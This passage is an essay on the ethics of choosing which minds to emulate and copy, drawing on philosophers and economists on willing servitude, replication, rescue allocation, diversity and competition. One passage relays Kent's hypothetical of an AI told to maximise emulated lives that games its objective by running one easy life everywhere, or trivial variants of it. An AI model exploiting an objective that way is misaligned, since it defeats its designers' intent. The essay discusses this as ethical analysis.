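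Copying creates a problem that parents don't have. Each couple chooses from its own few embryos, so even if every couple followed the principle, their children would all be different. An operator with a library of brain scans could apply the principle to the same scans every time there was room for another copy. If circumstances stayed the same, a million attempts to create the best life would produce a million copies of whoever was happiest.

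None of this applies to rescue choices, where each person passed over loses a future. Suppose two people are dying, one cheerful and one who has had depression for years, and a preservation team can reach only one of them. Sending the team to the cheerful person because she will enjoy her future more would penalise the other for having been ill. Choosing the kinder person would be no easier to defend, and medical panels that weighed patients' worth to society have drawn lasting criticism.

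Feygin and colleagues note at the end of their paper that emulation might be the only way to survive if the planet became unlivable for biological humans. They ask whether it should then be available to everyone, but don't answer. Their criteria make more sense for a first emulation whose donor is still alive, because the emulation is an additional mind and rejected candidates lose no more than unsuccessful job applicants do. If the scan destroys the brain of a dying volunteer, choosing whom to emulate may also determine who survives.

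### From Muller's plan to Graham's sperm bank

An earlier plan called for choosing donors of sperm, rather than of brain scans, partly for their character. In the 1930s the geneticist Hermann Muller, who later won a Nobel Prize, proposed using reproduction to spread superior heredity. He wanted donors who were cooperative as well as intelligent. According to Oxford University Press's OUPblog, he returned to the idea in the early 1960s, after scientists had learned to freeze sperm, and worked with Robert Graham, a wealthy maker of eyeglass lenses who funded the venture. The two men fell out, but after Muller's death Graham founded the Repository for Germinal Choice in California and at first put Muller's name on it. Accounts of the founding date range from 1971 to 1980.

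Cooperativeness seems to have disappeared from the plan. According to Wellcome Collection, many of the donors were successful mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers. Three Nobel laureates donated, but their donations produced no children. Slate reports that only one of them, William Shockley, publicly admitted donating, and his views on race, genes and intelligence had already made him a pariah. All the donors were white, according to IFLScience's *What Happened To The Children Of The Nobel Sperm Bank*.

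A man's profession is weak evidence of whether he is cooperative. A recruiter can look up a Nobel Prize or a list of patents, but nobody keeps a comparable record of kindness. People who set out to select for both intelligence and kindness can therefore easily end up selecting for intelligence, because it is easier to document.

The man in charge had also changed. San Diego Reader's *Where'd you get those genes* describes a 1970 book in which Graham argued that revolutions happen when "inferior stock" outnumbers the ruling classes. The parents didn't necessarily share his aims. For some, the bank simply offered control over how they had a child, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The “Nobel Prize Sperm Bank” Was Racist*. The bank produced 215 children by IFLScience's count and closed in 1999, after Graham's death.

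Emulation would avoid one weakness of the sperm bank. A donor passes on half his genes and none of his upbringing. Wellcome Collection gives the example of Mozart, who may have inherited some ability from his composer father but also had one-to-one tuition and a family that supported his music. An emulation would copy the adult, including everything experience had added, so a project that found a cooperative person would start with a cooperative emulation. But new owners could still keep the project's name and change whom it selects, as Graham did, and they could then copy their favourite donor without limit.

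### Would caring minds become willing servants?

Caring people may be easy to exploit. Suppose a nurse's emulation costs $1 an hour to run and her work earns $5. If she refuses to work for less than $3, her operator keeps $2. If she accepts $1 because her patients would suffer during a strike, the operator keeps $4. An operator who doesn't share her kindness still gains an extra $2 an hour from it, and so has a good reason to make more copies of her.

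*Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) begins with an extreme case from fiction. Klara, the artificial friend in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, is intelligent, has humanlike emotions and exists to look after a disabled girl. At the end of the novel she stands in a junkyard, content with how she has spent her life. Schwitzgebel argues that nobody should design a person to be reliably harmless to human interests or to share human goals, even if the person is happy, because a self-respecting person might need to put their own interests first.

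In *Designing People to Serve*, the philosopher Steve Petersen defends making people who love to serve. He imagines a machine that creates people with any inborn desires its user selects. One button makes a person who "likes nothing more than to do good". Petersen points out that natural selection might one day produce people like this, and that it wouldn't be wrong to give birth to one. The machine could make a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of such a person. If the natural person is free, he argues, the duplicate must be free too, and it is hard to see why making the duplicate would be wrong. He applies the same reasoning to people who love doing laundry.

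Petersen rejects the objection that artificial people designed to want to do laundry would lack autonomy, since everyone is born with desires they didn't choose. He argues that they could reason their way out of doing laundry, as Gandhi could with eating, and that it would then be wrong to make them continue. He also denies that they would be mere tools, because they would pursue their own ends while serving ours. He adds that we would owe them laundry to do even if people stopped wearing clothes.

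Another objection is that a life of laundry is less fulfilling than one spent on art. Petersen answers that the launderer could never have been a sculptor, because giving the machine different instructions would have produced someone else. He accepts that it may be better to create the sculptor if only one of them can exist. But if both can exist, creating the launderer adds a worthwhile life. Anyone who thinks this is wrong because better lives are possible would have to object to much ordinary reproduction.

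In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that creating willing servants would impair their autonomy even if they were happy and free to leave. These servants want only to satisfy human desires. One vacuums because somebody wants a clean room, and if that person stops caring about the room, the servant has no reason to clean it. Bales compares this with a well-known philosophical example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. She seems to lack self-respect, though even she probably has some wishes of her own.

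He also thinks the origin of a desire matters. In an example he takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean hypnotises Beth, a relaxed graduate student, to make her as hard-working as her colleague Ann. Their psychologies are now much the same, but Ann developed her ambitions herself and Beth didn't. If Beth is less autonomous than Ann, two similar minds can differ in autonomy because of their histories, and Petersen's argument from the duplicate fails.

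Beth's case is an imperfect match for that of a newly created servant, because the dean overwrote desires she already had, and the servant has no earlier self to overwrite. Petersen suspects that people who object to designed desires are really thinking of brainwashing. But Bales argues, without relying on brainwashing, that makers show disrespect when they direct a person's whole life toward the makers' own wishes. His point about desires that merely follow someone else's is stronger still, since it would apply even if the servant had come into existence by accident.

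Bales also argues that creating a servant can be wrong even if the servant would otherwise never have existed. He borrows the case of a couple who conceive a child to sell it into slavery. The couple act wrongly even if the child's life is better than no life, and he thinks the loss of autonomy helps to explain why. The example is persuasive against the general claim that an act must make someone worse off to be wrong. It is less persuasive about happy servants who can quit, because much of what people find terrible about slavery is force and misery. Petersen admits that he sometimes feels there is "something ethically fishy" about his own conclusion, and Bales wonders whether he is treating AI systems too much like humans.

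For minds chosen for care, the important question is whether wanting to help people is the same as wanting to obey them. Bales thinks minds made only to promote the good would also have impaired autonomy. But such a mind could at least judge for itself what is good, and refuse an order to do harm. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) goes further and argues that making a person for any purpose treats that person as a mere means, even if the purpose is for them to live freely. Bales suspects autonomy can survive if the makers choose goals for the new person's own flourishing and leave that person plenty of room to decide how to pursue them.

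These arguments apply most directly to AI systems whose makers choose their desires, much as companies already tune chatbots to please their users. They apply less to a nurse who volunteers for emulation because she is kind, since she developed her kindness over a lifetime and probably also has friends, hobbies and opinions about her employer. Her copies would inherit all of this. But if an operator runs a million copies of her because she won't demand more pay, they exist largely because her character serves the operator, which is close to what Bales objects to.

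A project can reduce the danger by selecting people who are willing to say no. Feygin and colleagues instead want a donor who is in some ways "passive" and averse to conflict. But a kind, passive nurse might go along with neglecting a patient to save money, which a more assertive one would refuse to do. If the people who control the emulations turn out to be the danger, passive emulations would be easier to exploit and less safe for everyone else.

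## The case for variety and equal claims over ranking

Ranking minds by earnings or by character can fill a population with copies of whoever scores highest. Some writers think it is a mistake to rank individuals at all. One might hold that a population is better when its members differ, or that people in need of rescue have equal claims whatever their merits. There is also a practical argument that varied groups solve problems better than groups of top performers.

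### Running Alice's life again

The physicist Adrian Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines several 21-year-olds who are dying of a disease that has spared their brains, with just enough time left to scan them. A programmer can then run Alice's life *N* times, or *N* different lives, one each for Alice, Bob and the others. These people are equally admirable and would have equally good lives. Each emulation lives in a rich simulated world, on a computer that has no effect on anything outside, and doesn't know about the other runs. Kent also assumes that every run of Alice's life is identical, with any random events in her simulated world drawn from the same stored list.

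On the additive view, each run has some positive value *V*, so *N* runs are worth *NV* no matter who lives them. Copying one emulation would probably cost less than scanning *N* brains, and engineers would only have to make one emulation run efficiently. Someone who accepts the additive view should therefore choose Alice for all *N* runs.

Kent describes two intuitions against this. Replication futility is the view that running Alice's life *N* times is no more valuable than running it once. Replication inferiority is the weaker view that *N* runs of Alice's life are worth less than *N* different lives, though the repeats may still add value.

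People can arrive at replication futility in two ways. They might accept that each run is a separate experience but think that once Alice's life has happened, repeating it adds nothing, even for Alice. Or they might deny that the runs are separate experiences. If experience depends only on how a system processes information, it shouldn't matter how many machines do the same processing. Kent points out that even counting the machines is hard, since one could mentally divide every wire in a computer and call the result several computers running in parallel.

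Ordinary diminishing returns don't easily explain replication inferiority. People value the eleventh orange less than the first because they get tired of oranges, but Alice can't get tired of lives she doesn't remember. Kent still finds it hard to escape the feeling that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. He also suggests that it may seem unjust to give Alice *N* lives and everyone else none. But this concern arises only because the programmer is choosing whom to rescue, and Bob and the others will die if Alice gets every run.

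A simple calculation, which is not Kent's, shows how much replication inferiority could matter. Suppose the best mind's life is worth 1 and each repeat is worth half as much as the one before. However many times it runs, the total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … < 2.

Three different lives worth 0.8 each total 2.4, which is more than a million runs of the best life are worth if repeats lose value quickly enough. On the additive view, repeats keep their full value, so three runs of the best life are worth 3, more than the three different lives. With room for only three runs, the different lives are worth more if each repeat is worth less than about 78% of the run before.

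The additive view is most convincing for bad lives. Suppose someone runs a year of constant pain once, then runs it another thousand times. Few people would say the later runs do no harm. Anyone who believes in replication futility must either say that or explain why repeated pain counts when repeated happiness doesn't.

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit considered a related case in which a machine destroys a person and builds two replicas elsewhere. He thought this would be about as good as ordinary survival, even though the replicas would have twice as many years to live between them. Kent takes this as a sign that Parfit leaned towards replication futility, but notes that Parfit never explained why the extra years count for so little.

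### Near-copies and whole populations

The programmer could easily avoid exact repeats, for instance by briefly changing the shade of one pixel in Alice's visual field. Kent argues that a glitch that small would barely affect the value of anyone's life, so if a perfect copy adds no value, a copy with a glitch adds almost none. He thinks the same is true of a small difference that lasts a lifetime, such as a slightly different experience of the colour red.

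He applies this to an AI system told to produce as many emulated human lives as possible. It might find the life that is easiest to emulate and run it everywhere. If its designers then told it that identical lives don't count separately, it might produce trivial variations on the same life. To prevent this, the designers would need a measure of the distance between any two lives, *d*(*L*, *L*′), and a function *V*(*L*₁, …, *L*ₙ) that assigns a value to the whole set of lives.

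With a function like this, nobody could rank minds one at a time, because what each mind adds depends on which others exist. Alice's life might add a great deal to a world without her and very little to a world that already has a copy of her. Kent doesn't specify the distance measure or the function, and he knows of nobody who claims to have fully satisfactory answers.

The argument is weaker for minds that have jobs. Kent's runs are isolated and identical, but two copies of a lawyer start to diverge once they take different clients. After ten years they may have different friends and opinions, and deleting either would destroy something the other lacks. Kent's reasoning about near-copies fits best when copies exist for only a few hours, as many would in Hanson's forecast. For longer lives, it implies that a copy's value should rise gradually as it diverges, but it doesn't establish how different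 two copies must become before each counts fully. The preference for variety counts against a world of a few hundred lineages, but more weakly the more the copies within each lineage differ.

Measuring similarity becomes dangerous when people apply it to humans who already exist. Kent quotes the song "Little Boxes", in which doctors, lawyers and business executives all look the same. Someone who took this literally might think ten lawyers matter less than ten people with different jobs. Kent suggests that a sensible measure would treat any two humans alive today as infinitely far apart for practical purposes. He warns that arguments for other measures risk being "lightly coded attempts to dehumanize some disfavoured groups".

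He doesn't think this settles the question for all future populations. If the range of possible lives is limited in the right way, a large enough population must contain near-duplicates, just as any 367 people must include two who share a birthday.

Variety is a more reasonable aim when choosing whom to create than when choosing whom to rescue. If a project has room for one more emulation, its operators might well prefer a new person to another copy of someone they already run. But if two sisters who have led similar lives are both dying, and there is room to save two people, the sisters' similarity is no reason to save only one of them and give the other place to a more unusual stranger.

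### Equal chances of rescue

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), the philosopher John Taurek argued that a rescuer need not favour the larger group. He imagined a drug that could save either five people, who each need a fifth of it, or one man, who needs all of it. Taurek would flip a coin to give each of the six a 50% chance of survival. In his view, one person's loss can't be added to another's to make a larger loss, because nobody suffers the loss of five lives. *Saving People and Flipping Coins* (2009) connects the coin toss with the principle of giving everyone the greatest equal chance available. Taurek's readers disagree about whether he thought the rescuer had to toss the coin or was free to choose.

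*Don't Count on Taurek* argues that ignoring numbers leads to inconsistent choices. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes the middle position that giving people equal chances has moral value, but that this doesn't mean we should always toss a coin. This seems right, because a coin toss gives David a fair chance but also carries a 50% risk of letting five people die to save him.

A coin toss may not be the only way to treat people equally. Lecture notes from Pomona College discuss a choice between saving two people together and saving one alone. Each person could have a one-in-three chance of being picked. Since picking either member of the pair saves both, the pair might have a two-in-three chance of being saved.

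Digital minds could exploit this kind of lottery by copying themselves. If 100 copies of one person were in danger on one server and a stranger on another, the copies would have a 100 in 101 chance of being saved, or about 99%. Taurek's coin toss would give the stranger a 50% chance. So would counting all the copies as one claimant, which someone who accepts replication futility might do if the copies were identical. Counting them as one would be much harder to justify if they had spent decades apart.

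### Ten brains and two places

Doctors have long had to choose between patients when they can't treat everyone. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, assess eight principles for choosing, which aim at equal treatment, priority for the worst-off, the greatest total benefit, or social usefulness. They reject ability to pay from the start as a basis for allocating scarce life-saving treatment. If they are right, and preservation is a kind of treatment, the economic criterion should not be used to decide which digital minds to rescue.

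Suppose a company that stores preserved brains is about to close. It has ten brains and enough money to scan and run two of them, and the other eight will decay. Two brains are in excellent condition, and each has a 90% chance of producing a working emulation. Two are badly damaged and each has a 10% chance, while the other six each have a 50% chance. Those six include two people who died at 19 and 24, an engineer who knows how to repair the scanner, and a volunteer who was seriously injured in an early trial of the technology. Everyone except the two young people died after 60.

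| Principle | Who gets a place | Recommendation of Persad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Any two, with a 20% chance each | Include |
| First come, first served | The two who signed up earliest | Exclude |
| Sickest first | The two with damaged brains | Exclude |
| Youngest first | The two who died at 19 and 24 | Include |
| Most lives saved | The two with the best-preserved brains | Include |
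| Most years of life | The two who would run longest | Include |
| Instrumental value | The engineer, if she could help save others | Include only in some public health emergencies |
| Reciprocity | The injured volunteer | Include only for irreplaceable people who have suffered serious losses |

A lottery is hard to corrupt and needs little information about the candidates. In this case it would save one person on average, whereas choosing the best-preserved brains would save 1.8. Persad and colleagues object that choosing those who signed up first, which may look like a natural lottery, favours people who are wealthy and well connected. For brain preservation, it would also favour those who heard about the technology early.

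The principle of helping the neediest could favour either of two pairs. If the neediest are those in the worst condition now, the damaged brains get the places, and on average only 0.2 people survive. Persad and colleagues think this version of the principle wrongly assumes that scarcity is temporary and that the rescuer can save the others later. If the neediest are those who have had the least life, the two young people get the places. That would save one person on average, 0.8 fewer than choosing the best-preserved brains.

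Counting years of life works badly for emulations, which need not age. How long an emulation runs could depend on how long someone pays for its hardware, so the principle might favour people who left large estates, making selection depend on ability to pay again.

The engineer has a strong claim if she could repair the scanner in time to rescue the other eight, and even the people she displaces would then have a reason to want her chosen. Persad and colleagues allow priority for someone who is truly indispensable because it helps others, not because her life is worth more. A broader test of social worth could reward people for being conventional, as critics said Seattle's dialysis committees did in the 1960s. Some of the exclusions that Feygin and colleagues propose also treat a psychiatric diagnosis as a mark against someone's character, which none of the eight principles does.

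Since no single principle covers everything that matters, Persad and colleagues combine several into the complete lives system. It gives weight to youth, the likely benefit of treatment and the number of lives saved, uses lotteries to decide close cases, and counts instrumental value in public health emergencies. People between roughly 15 and 40 get the best chance of treatment, because they have lived fewer years than older people and, unlike infants, have already formed long-term plans and received years of education and care.

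This system would probably favour the people who died at 19 and 24, but Persad and colleagues call it a framework and not an algorithm, so it doesn't specify how to weigh youth against the better condition of other brains. What counts as a complete life would also be less clear for a mind that doesn't age.

### Do varied groups solve problems better?

Variety might also be useful. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, consider an organisation that tests 1,000 capable applicants for work on a hard problem. It could hire 20 of the top scorers or 20 applicants at random. They describe conditions under which the random group would do better.

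They tested the idea in a simulation where solvers search for high values among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Every solver has a list of three different step lengths from 1 to 12. It checks the point at each of those distances ahead, moves when it finds a higher value, and stops when all three checks fail. In a team, the next solver starts where the last one got stuck, and they continue until nobody can improve the result.

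Teams of the ten best solvers averaged 92.56 over 50 trials, while teams of ten random solvers averaged 94.53. The best solvers tended to have similar lists, so they could help one another less. The gap was smaller with teams of 20, where the best solvers averaged 93.78 and the random solvers 94.72. Individual ability varied very little in this simulation, which made it easier for the more varied teams to do better. In one representative run, the best solver averaged 87.3 when working alone and the worst averaged 84.3.

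Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which has four main conditions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver always finds the best solution.
- For any solution except the best, at least one solver can find an improvement.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

They concluded that if an organisation draws solvers at random from such a population, then for some group sizes a random team beats a team of the top performers. The top team is chosen from a much larger set of draws, which includes many copies of the best solver, so it consists entirely of those copies and they all get stuck in the same places.

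*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four solutions, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The best solver can improve the first solution to the second and the third to the fourth, but gets stuck on the second. A weaker solver can only improve the second to the third. Starting from the worst solution, a million copies of the best solver will stop at 0.5, while a single copy working with the weaker solver will reach 1.

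The theorem has been influential. According to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise*, a brief to the US Supreme Court used it to support diversity in the armed forces. But in 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that it was false as stated, because it can fail when two solutions have the same value. She considers the corrected version trivial, because a whole group that always succeeds together obviously does better than a best solver who sometimes fails.

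Thompson also objects that the theorem does not apply to hiring. In her example with six solvers, the random team is 50 draws from the six, and the top team is the best 50 of 10,000 draws. To build teams this way, an employer would need many clones of every applicant.

An operator of emulations could actually make those clones. But the proof also assumes that copies working together do no better than one. As Thompson points out, ten copies of an algorithm for painting a house would paint the same wall ten times, which ten people are unlikely to do. Ten emulations of one painter could also agree to paint different walls. Romaniega argues that 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao could achieve more than one by dividing up a problem. They would still share his blind spots at first, so a different mathematician might notice something they had all missed.

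The simulation may show the benefits of randomness more than of variety. When Thompson repeated it with teams that were as varied as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, those teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) rejects her mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but finds considerable value in her discussion of randomisation. If she is right, a lottery might produce better teams than a committee that tries to pick the most varied group.

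Later research suggests that the benefits of diversity depend on the problem. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that random groups tend to be more varied than groups of experts when a problem has many dead ends and many possible ways to search for a solution. Experiments with people have had mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a study in which Hong and Page's prediction held when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the original models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models aren't reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

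Even if varied teams work better, that doesn't necessarily count against letting the market choose. In Romaniega's example, a second copy of the best solver adds nothing, while the weaker solver raises the average result from 0.75 to 1. An employer who understood this would pay for the weaker solver. The economic criterion can therefore support as much variety as buyers find useful.

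## Would competition preserve care and creativity?

Employers will pay for variety, kindness and imagination when these traits earn them money. If this demand were enough to keep the traits common, people who value them for their own sake would have little to fear from competition between digital minds, but Bostrom (2004) argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that it might not be. Competition could go on producing ever more capable systems while eliminating everything that makes them worth having. He claimed only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that this won't happen.

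### Why past progress is weak evidence

Bostrom argues against the "Panglossian" view, named after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. A Panglossian expects evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, to keep improving things because life began with simple replicators and went on to produce brains, language and science.

One objection is that past progress may have been luck. Suppose that life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began, before any observers evolved. Observers would exist only on the remaining planets, and they would still look back on a long record of success. A history like ours is therefore weak evidence of how likely progress was.

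Bostrom's other objection would hold even if progress so far had been nearly inevitable. Traits spread because they help their owners reproduce in particular conditions, and conditions change. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible today would donate constantly to sperm banks, but hardly anyone does, because human desires evolved before sperm banks existed. Given enough time in stable conditions, evolution would probably favour people who want descendants for their own sake or who dislike birth control. This change is slow in humans because generations are long, and the leisure that people now spend on music and friendship may depend on that delay. Minds that can copy themselves could change in the same way almost at once, and incomes would fall towards subsistence much as Hanson predicts.

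Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* illustrates the danger with an experiment from 1967. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials for copying it, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make protein coats, so strands without the instructions for them copied faster. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220. A mind in an economy has to do useful work as well as multiply, so competition couldn't strip it down that far. But the experiment shows how quickly selection can remove whatever a new environment makes unnecessary.

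### Outsourcing a mind piece by piece

In one of Bostrom's two scenarios, engineers learn to separate an emulation's abilities into modules and connect modules from different minds. An emulation that does its own accounts finds it cheaper to hire an arithmetic module. Later it hires a language module, and eventually an executive module that scans its goals and makes its decisions. Each step makes business sense. Emulations that prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, and they gradually lose ground to their rivals.

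The resulting economy might contain structures far more intricate than a human brain but no conscious beings. Bostrom compares these structures to corporations, which most people assume have no feelings beyond those of the people in them. We close a company without regret once it no longer serves anyone. A world that contained only such structures could be immensely rich without anyone to enjoy the wealth.

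Bostrom allows that a mathematics module may need to be tailored to a particular language module, and both to a particular executive module. The most efficient unit might then be about as complex as a human mind. He sees no compelling reason to expect this, since human minds evolved within the limits of brains that can't swap parts. The scenario also requires an executive module that can manage a life without experiencing anything. Using a calculator doesn't make people less conscious, and nobody knows whether outsourcing could go far enough to leave no experience at all.

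### Work without play

In Bostrom's other scenario, minds remain conscious but lose most of what people enjoy. Predispositions towards humour, love, games, art and parenting helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But in a future economy, the fittest mind might do nothing but "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive competition just because they impress others. A talent for poetry or dancing may advertise a good mind in the way a peacock's tail advertises health. The tail is a costly signal, meaning a display that only a healthy bird can grow. But many such displays in nature serve to attract mates, and emulations can reproduce without mating. Better methods of checking quality may also replace display. Lenders already prefer bank statements to Rolex watches as evidence of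 wealth, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would not need to judge it by its poems. Even if costly signals survive, they may be worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed at potlatch ceremonies by publicly destroying their own wealth.

This argument is stronger for art as advertising than for creativity in general. An engineer's imagination can earn money by solving problems, whether or not it impresses anyone. But the market would favour the kinds of imagination that solve paying customers' problems, not a love of writing poems that nobody buys.

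Hard work might at least be enjoyable. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, warns against guessing how emulations would feel by imagining ourselves in their place. Owners could adjust an emulation's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, so its happiness would depend on which mood is most productive. Most people today say they are fairly happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Perhaps a similar mood would also suit emulations at work.

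But cheerfulness may have spread among humans because it made them popular, and it may use energy that a more sullen worker would save. Joyful workers might also be more prone to fanciful thinking, which many employers don't want. Bostrom leaves open which mood would be most productive. An emulation economy could be close to paradise if joyful eagerness is best for most jobs, but far worse than ordinary poverty if anxious concentration is. He would therefore want someone to have the power to intervene, and perhaps a way for emulations to end their lives if they became unbearable.

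In *Book Review* (2016), a review of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that small changes to minds could quickly produce this kind of world. Hanson expects engineers to find useful adjustments to emulated brains. Alexander thinks employers would soon apply an improved version of today's stimulants to particular brain regions, so that workers' thoughts could never wander. He also worries that bosses could control workers' reward centres, which could leave them wanting to think only about the task.

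Alexander illustrates where this could end with a company that makes car batteries. At first its inventor wants to help humanity, its workers support their families, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software because it is more profitable. Banks run by algorithms replace the shareholders, and the batteries go into lorries that supply other automated companies. The economy keeps growing, but no one benefits from it. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between this economy and a world of emulations with fully adjusted minds.

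He admits that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who are really happy working eighteen hours a day. He objects instead that people want more from the future than security and contentment, and may defend these further values even if they are provincial. That is a reason for us to resist such a future, but it wouldn't persuade the people living in it.

### How much can a valued trait cost?

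The danger to a trait depends on how much it slows population growth. Suppose two groups of emulations start out equal in number. One group devotes everything to growth, and the other keeps some time for love and art. If this makes the second group 1% smaller than it would otherwise be after each doubling, its share of the population falls from 50% to about 27% after 100 doublings. If the reduction is 10%, its share falls to about 0.003%. A hundred doublings would multiply a population by about 10³⁰, so physical limits would probably stop the growth sooner.

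This makes the optimistic case more plausible for traits that need few resources. The capacity to enjoy things may take up very little of the hardware needed for an intelligent mind. Engineers might also make minds that like their work without removing much else that people value. And if growth stops because nobody can build more hardware, minds that own their hardware outright could work less hard and spend the rest of their lives on whatever they enjoy.

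Bostrom notes that a group can lose a competition by running out of resources and disappearing, or by surviving, perhaps with as many members as before, while its share of the world shrinks. In the example, both groups grow enormously before any limit applies. He would still call the loss of share a disaster, because minds with nothing worthwhile in their lives would use resources that could have supported better lives. Someone who mainly wants care and creativity to survive somewhere might disagree.

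Those traits may also survive outside the labour market. In his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that biological humans will eventually be uncompetitive at almost all work, but he distinguishes the worker from the values that direct the work. A parent can hire a guard to protect her children even if the guard doesn't love them and the children earn nothing. In the same way, AI systems might earn money for people to spend on caring and creative lives that could never pay for themselves.

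Competition would best preserve care and creativity if people with good values could copy their rivals' tactics and differ only in how they use what they win. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He thinks it may well be false. His main example is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts might use up most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1% faster, and anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else would hesitate to do the same. Good people may also refuse to lie or exploit others, spend time reflecting on their plans, or have vulnerable humans to protect, which puts them at a disadvantage against a ruthless rival who does none of this.

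An agreement to slow down can help in an ordinary arms race, because everyone would prefer to spend less on weapons. It wouldn't help with "locusts", agents that value the race itself. How much harm they could do is uncertain. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts alone would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith warns against assuming that a world of locusts would be empty. They would need intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems, and any sufficiently intelligent mind that can reflect on itself may be conscious. He is more doubtful about love, because competition can reward cooperation but gives the strong little reason to be kind to the weak.

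### Changing what pays

Bostrom calls minds that keep their consciousness and their enjoyment of worthwhile activities "eudaemonic agents", from a Greek word for flourishing. He considers two ways to protect them. The first is to stop other kinds of mind from arising. Engineers could check that every copy exactly matched its original, but a mind can also change by learning, growing or adding new modules. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to multiply faster, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

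Bostrom prefers to change what competition rewards, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. Suppose outsourcing one task saves an emulation $0.10 an hour and outsourcing another saves $0.50. With an hourly tax of $0.12 on each, the emulation would save money by keeping the first task and outsourcing the second. A ban on outsourcing would also lose the $0.50 saving. Bostrom does not want to remove every mind that lacks a worthwhile inner life, since unconscious machines that own property could still enrich everyone else.

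People who care about eudaemonic minds could pay for them, but Bostrom gives three reasons why this might not be enough. More productive rivals might steal from these supporters or influence the law in their own favour. The supporters' values, or their descendants' values, might change. Supporters may also leave the expense to others. If a million people want such minds to exist in the distant future, each knows that one contribution will hardly matter, so they may all spend their money elsewhere and lose something they wanted.

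A region that taxed efficient minds would grow more slowly than one that didn't, so Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could make such a policy last. A singleton is a world order with a single highest decision-making power, which could be a democratic world government or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforce. He acknowledges that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

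A singleton might not have to catch every violation. Most laws keep crime at a tolerable level without eliminating it, and an authority might safely ignore illegal minds while they were rare. But minds can be copied quickly, which leaves the authority little time to react. If illegal minds make up 1% of a population and double every month while the number of other minds stays the same, they will be the majority after seven months. The authority would have longer to react if breaking the rules brought only a small advantage.

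### What employers pay for care

Present wages show how well caring work pays now, though not what would happen to minds that anyone can copy. England, Budig and Folbre (2001), in *Wages of Virtue*, define care work as a face-to-face service that develops someone's health, skills or other capabilities. They used annual interviews with 10,670 Americans from 1982 to 1993, which gave 85,880 person-years of data. They compared the same person's pay in different jobs, which removes the effect of any stable personal trait, such as ambition, that might affect both whether someone does care work and how much they earn. They also controlled for education, experience and the demands of each job.

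According to *Who Cares* (Hirsch and Manzella, 2014), the published version of the study found that care work paid women 5% less and men 6% less. Childcare workers did badly, but in the group that included nurses and therapists, women earned 8% more and men 4% more. Doctors seemed to earn less than expected, probably because everyone in the sample was under 36.

Budig, Hodges and England, in *Wages of Nurturant and Reproductive Care Workers*, later followed the same generation until 2012, using 183,457 person-years. Their estimates for face-to-face care, compared with jobs outside the care sector, show how much depends on what one holds constant:

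| What the comparison takes into account | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Only where people live | +4% | +6% |
| Also each person's stable traits | −9% | −5% |
| Also education, experience, hours and the job's mental demands | −16% | −15% |
| Also the share of women in the occupation | −14% | −11% |

Care workers earned slightly more in the first comparison because they tended to have more education and harder jobs than other workers. Once the researchers adjusted for these differences, care workers' pay looked low. The care jobs with the strictest education and licensing requirements, such as doctor and registered nurse, still paid more than comparable jobs. Restricting who can enter an occupation keeps its wages up, but minds that could copy themselves would weaken this protection unless each copy needed its own licence.

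Hirsch and Manzella found a smaller penalty by rating how much caring every occupation involves, instead of dividing jobs into care and non-care. They followed about 19,000 women and 22,000 men who changed occupation, and found that a rise of one standard deviation in their caring index lowered pay by about 2%. Budig and colleagues object that such ratings can be confusing, since ambulance drivers and clergy score higher than childcare workers on "assisting and caring" but lower on "concern for others". Folbre (2020) reported a much larger penalty, with essential workers in care services earning about 19% less than other essential workers after adjusting for gender, education, race and other factors. Together, the American studies make some penalty likely, but its size depends heavily on which jobs count as care and which workers one compares. A British study that Hirsch and Manzella describe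 found that doctors earned 33% more than their peers outside care, nurses 10% more and teachers 5% more.

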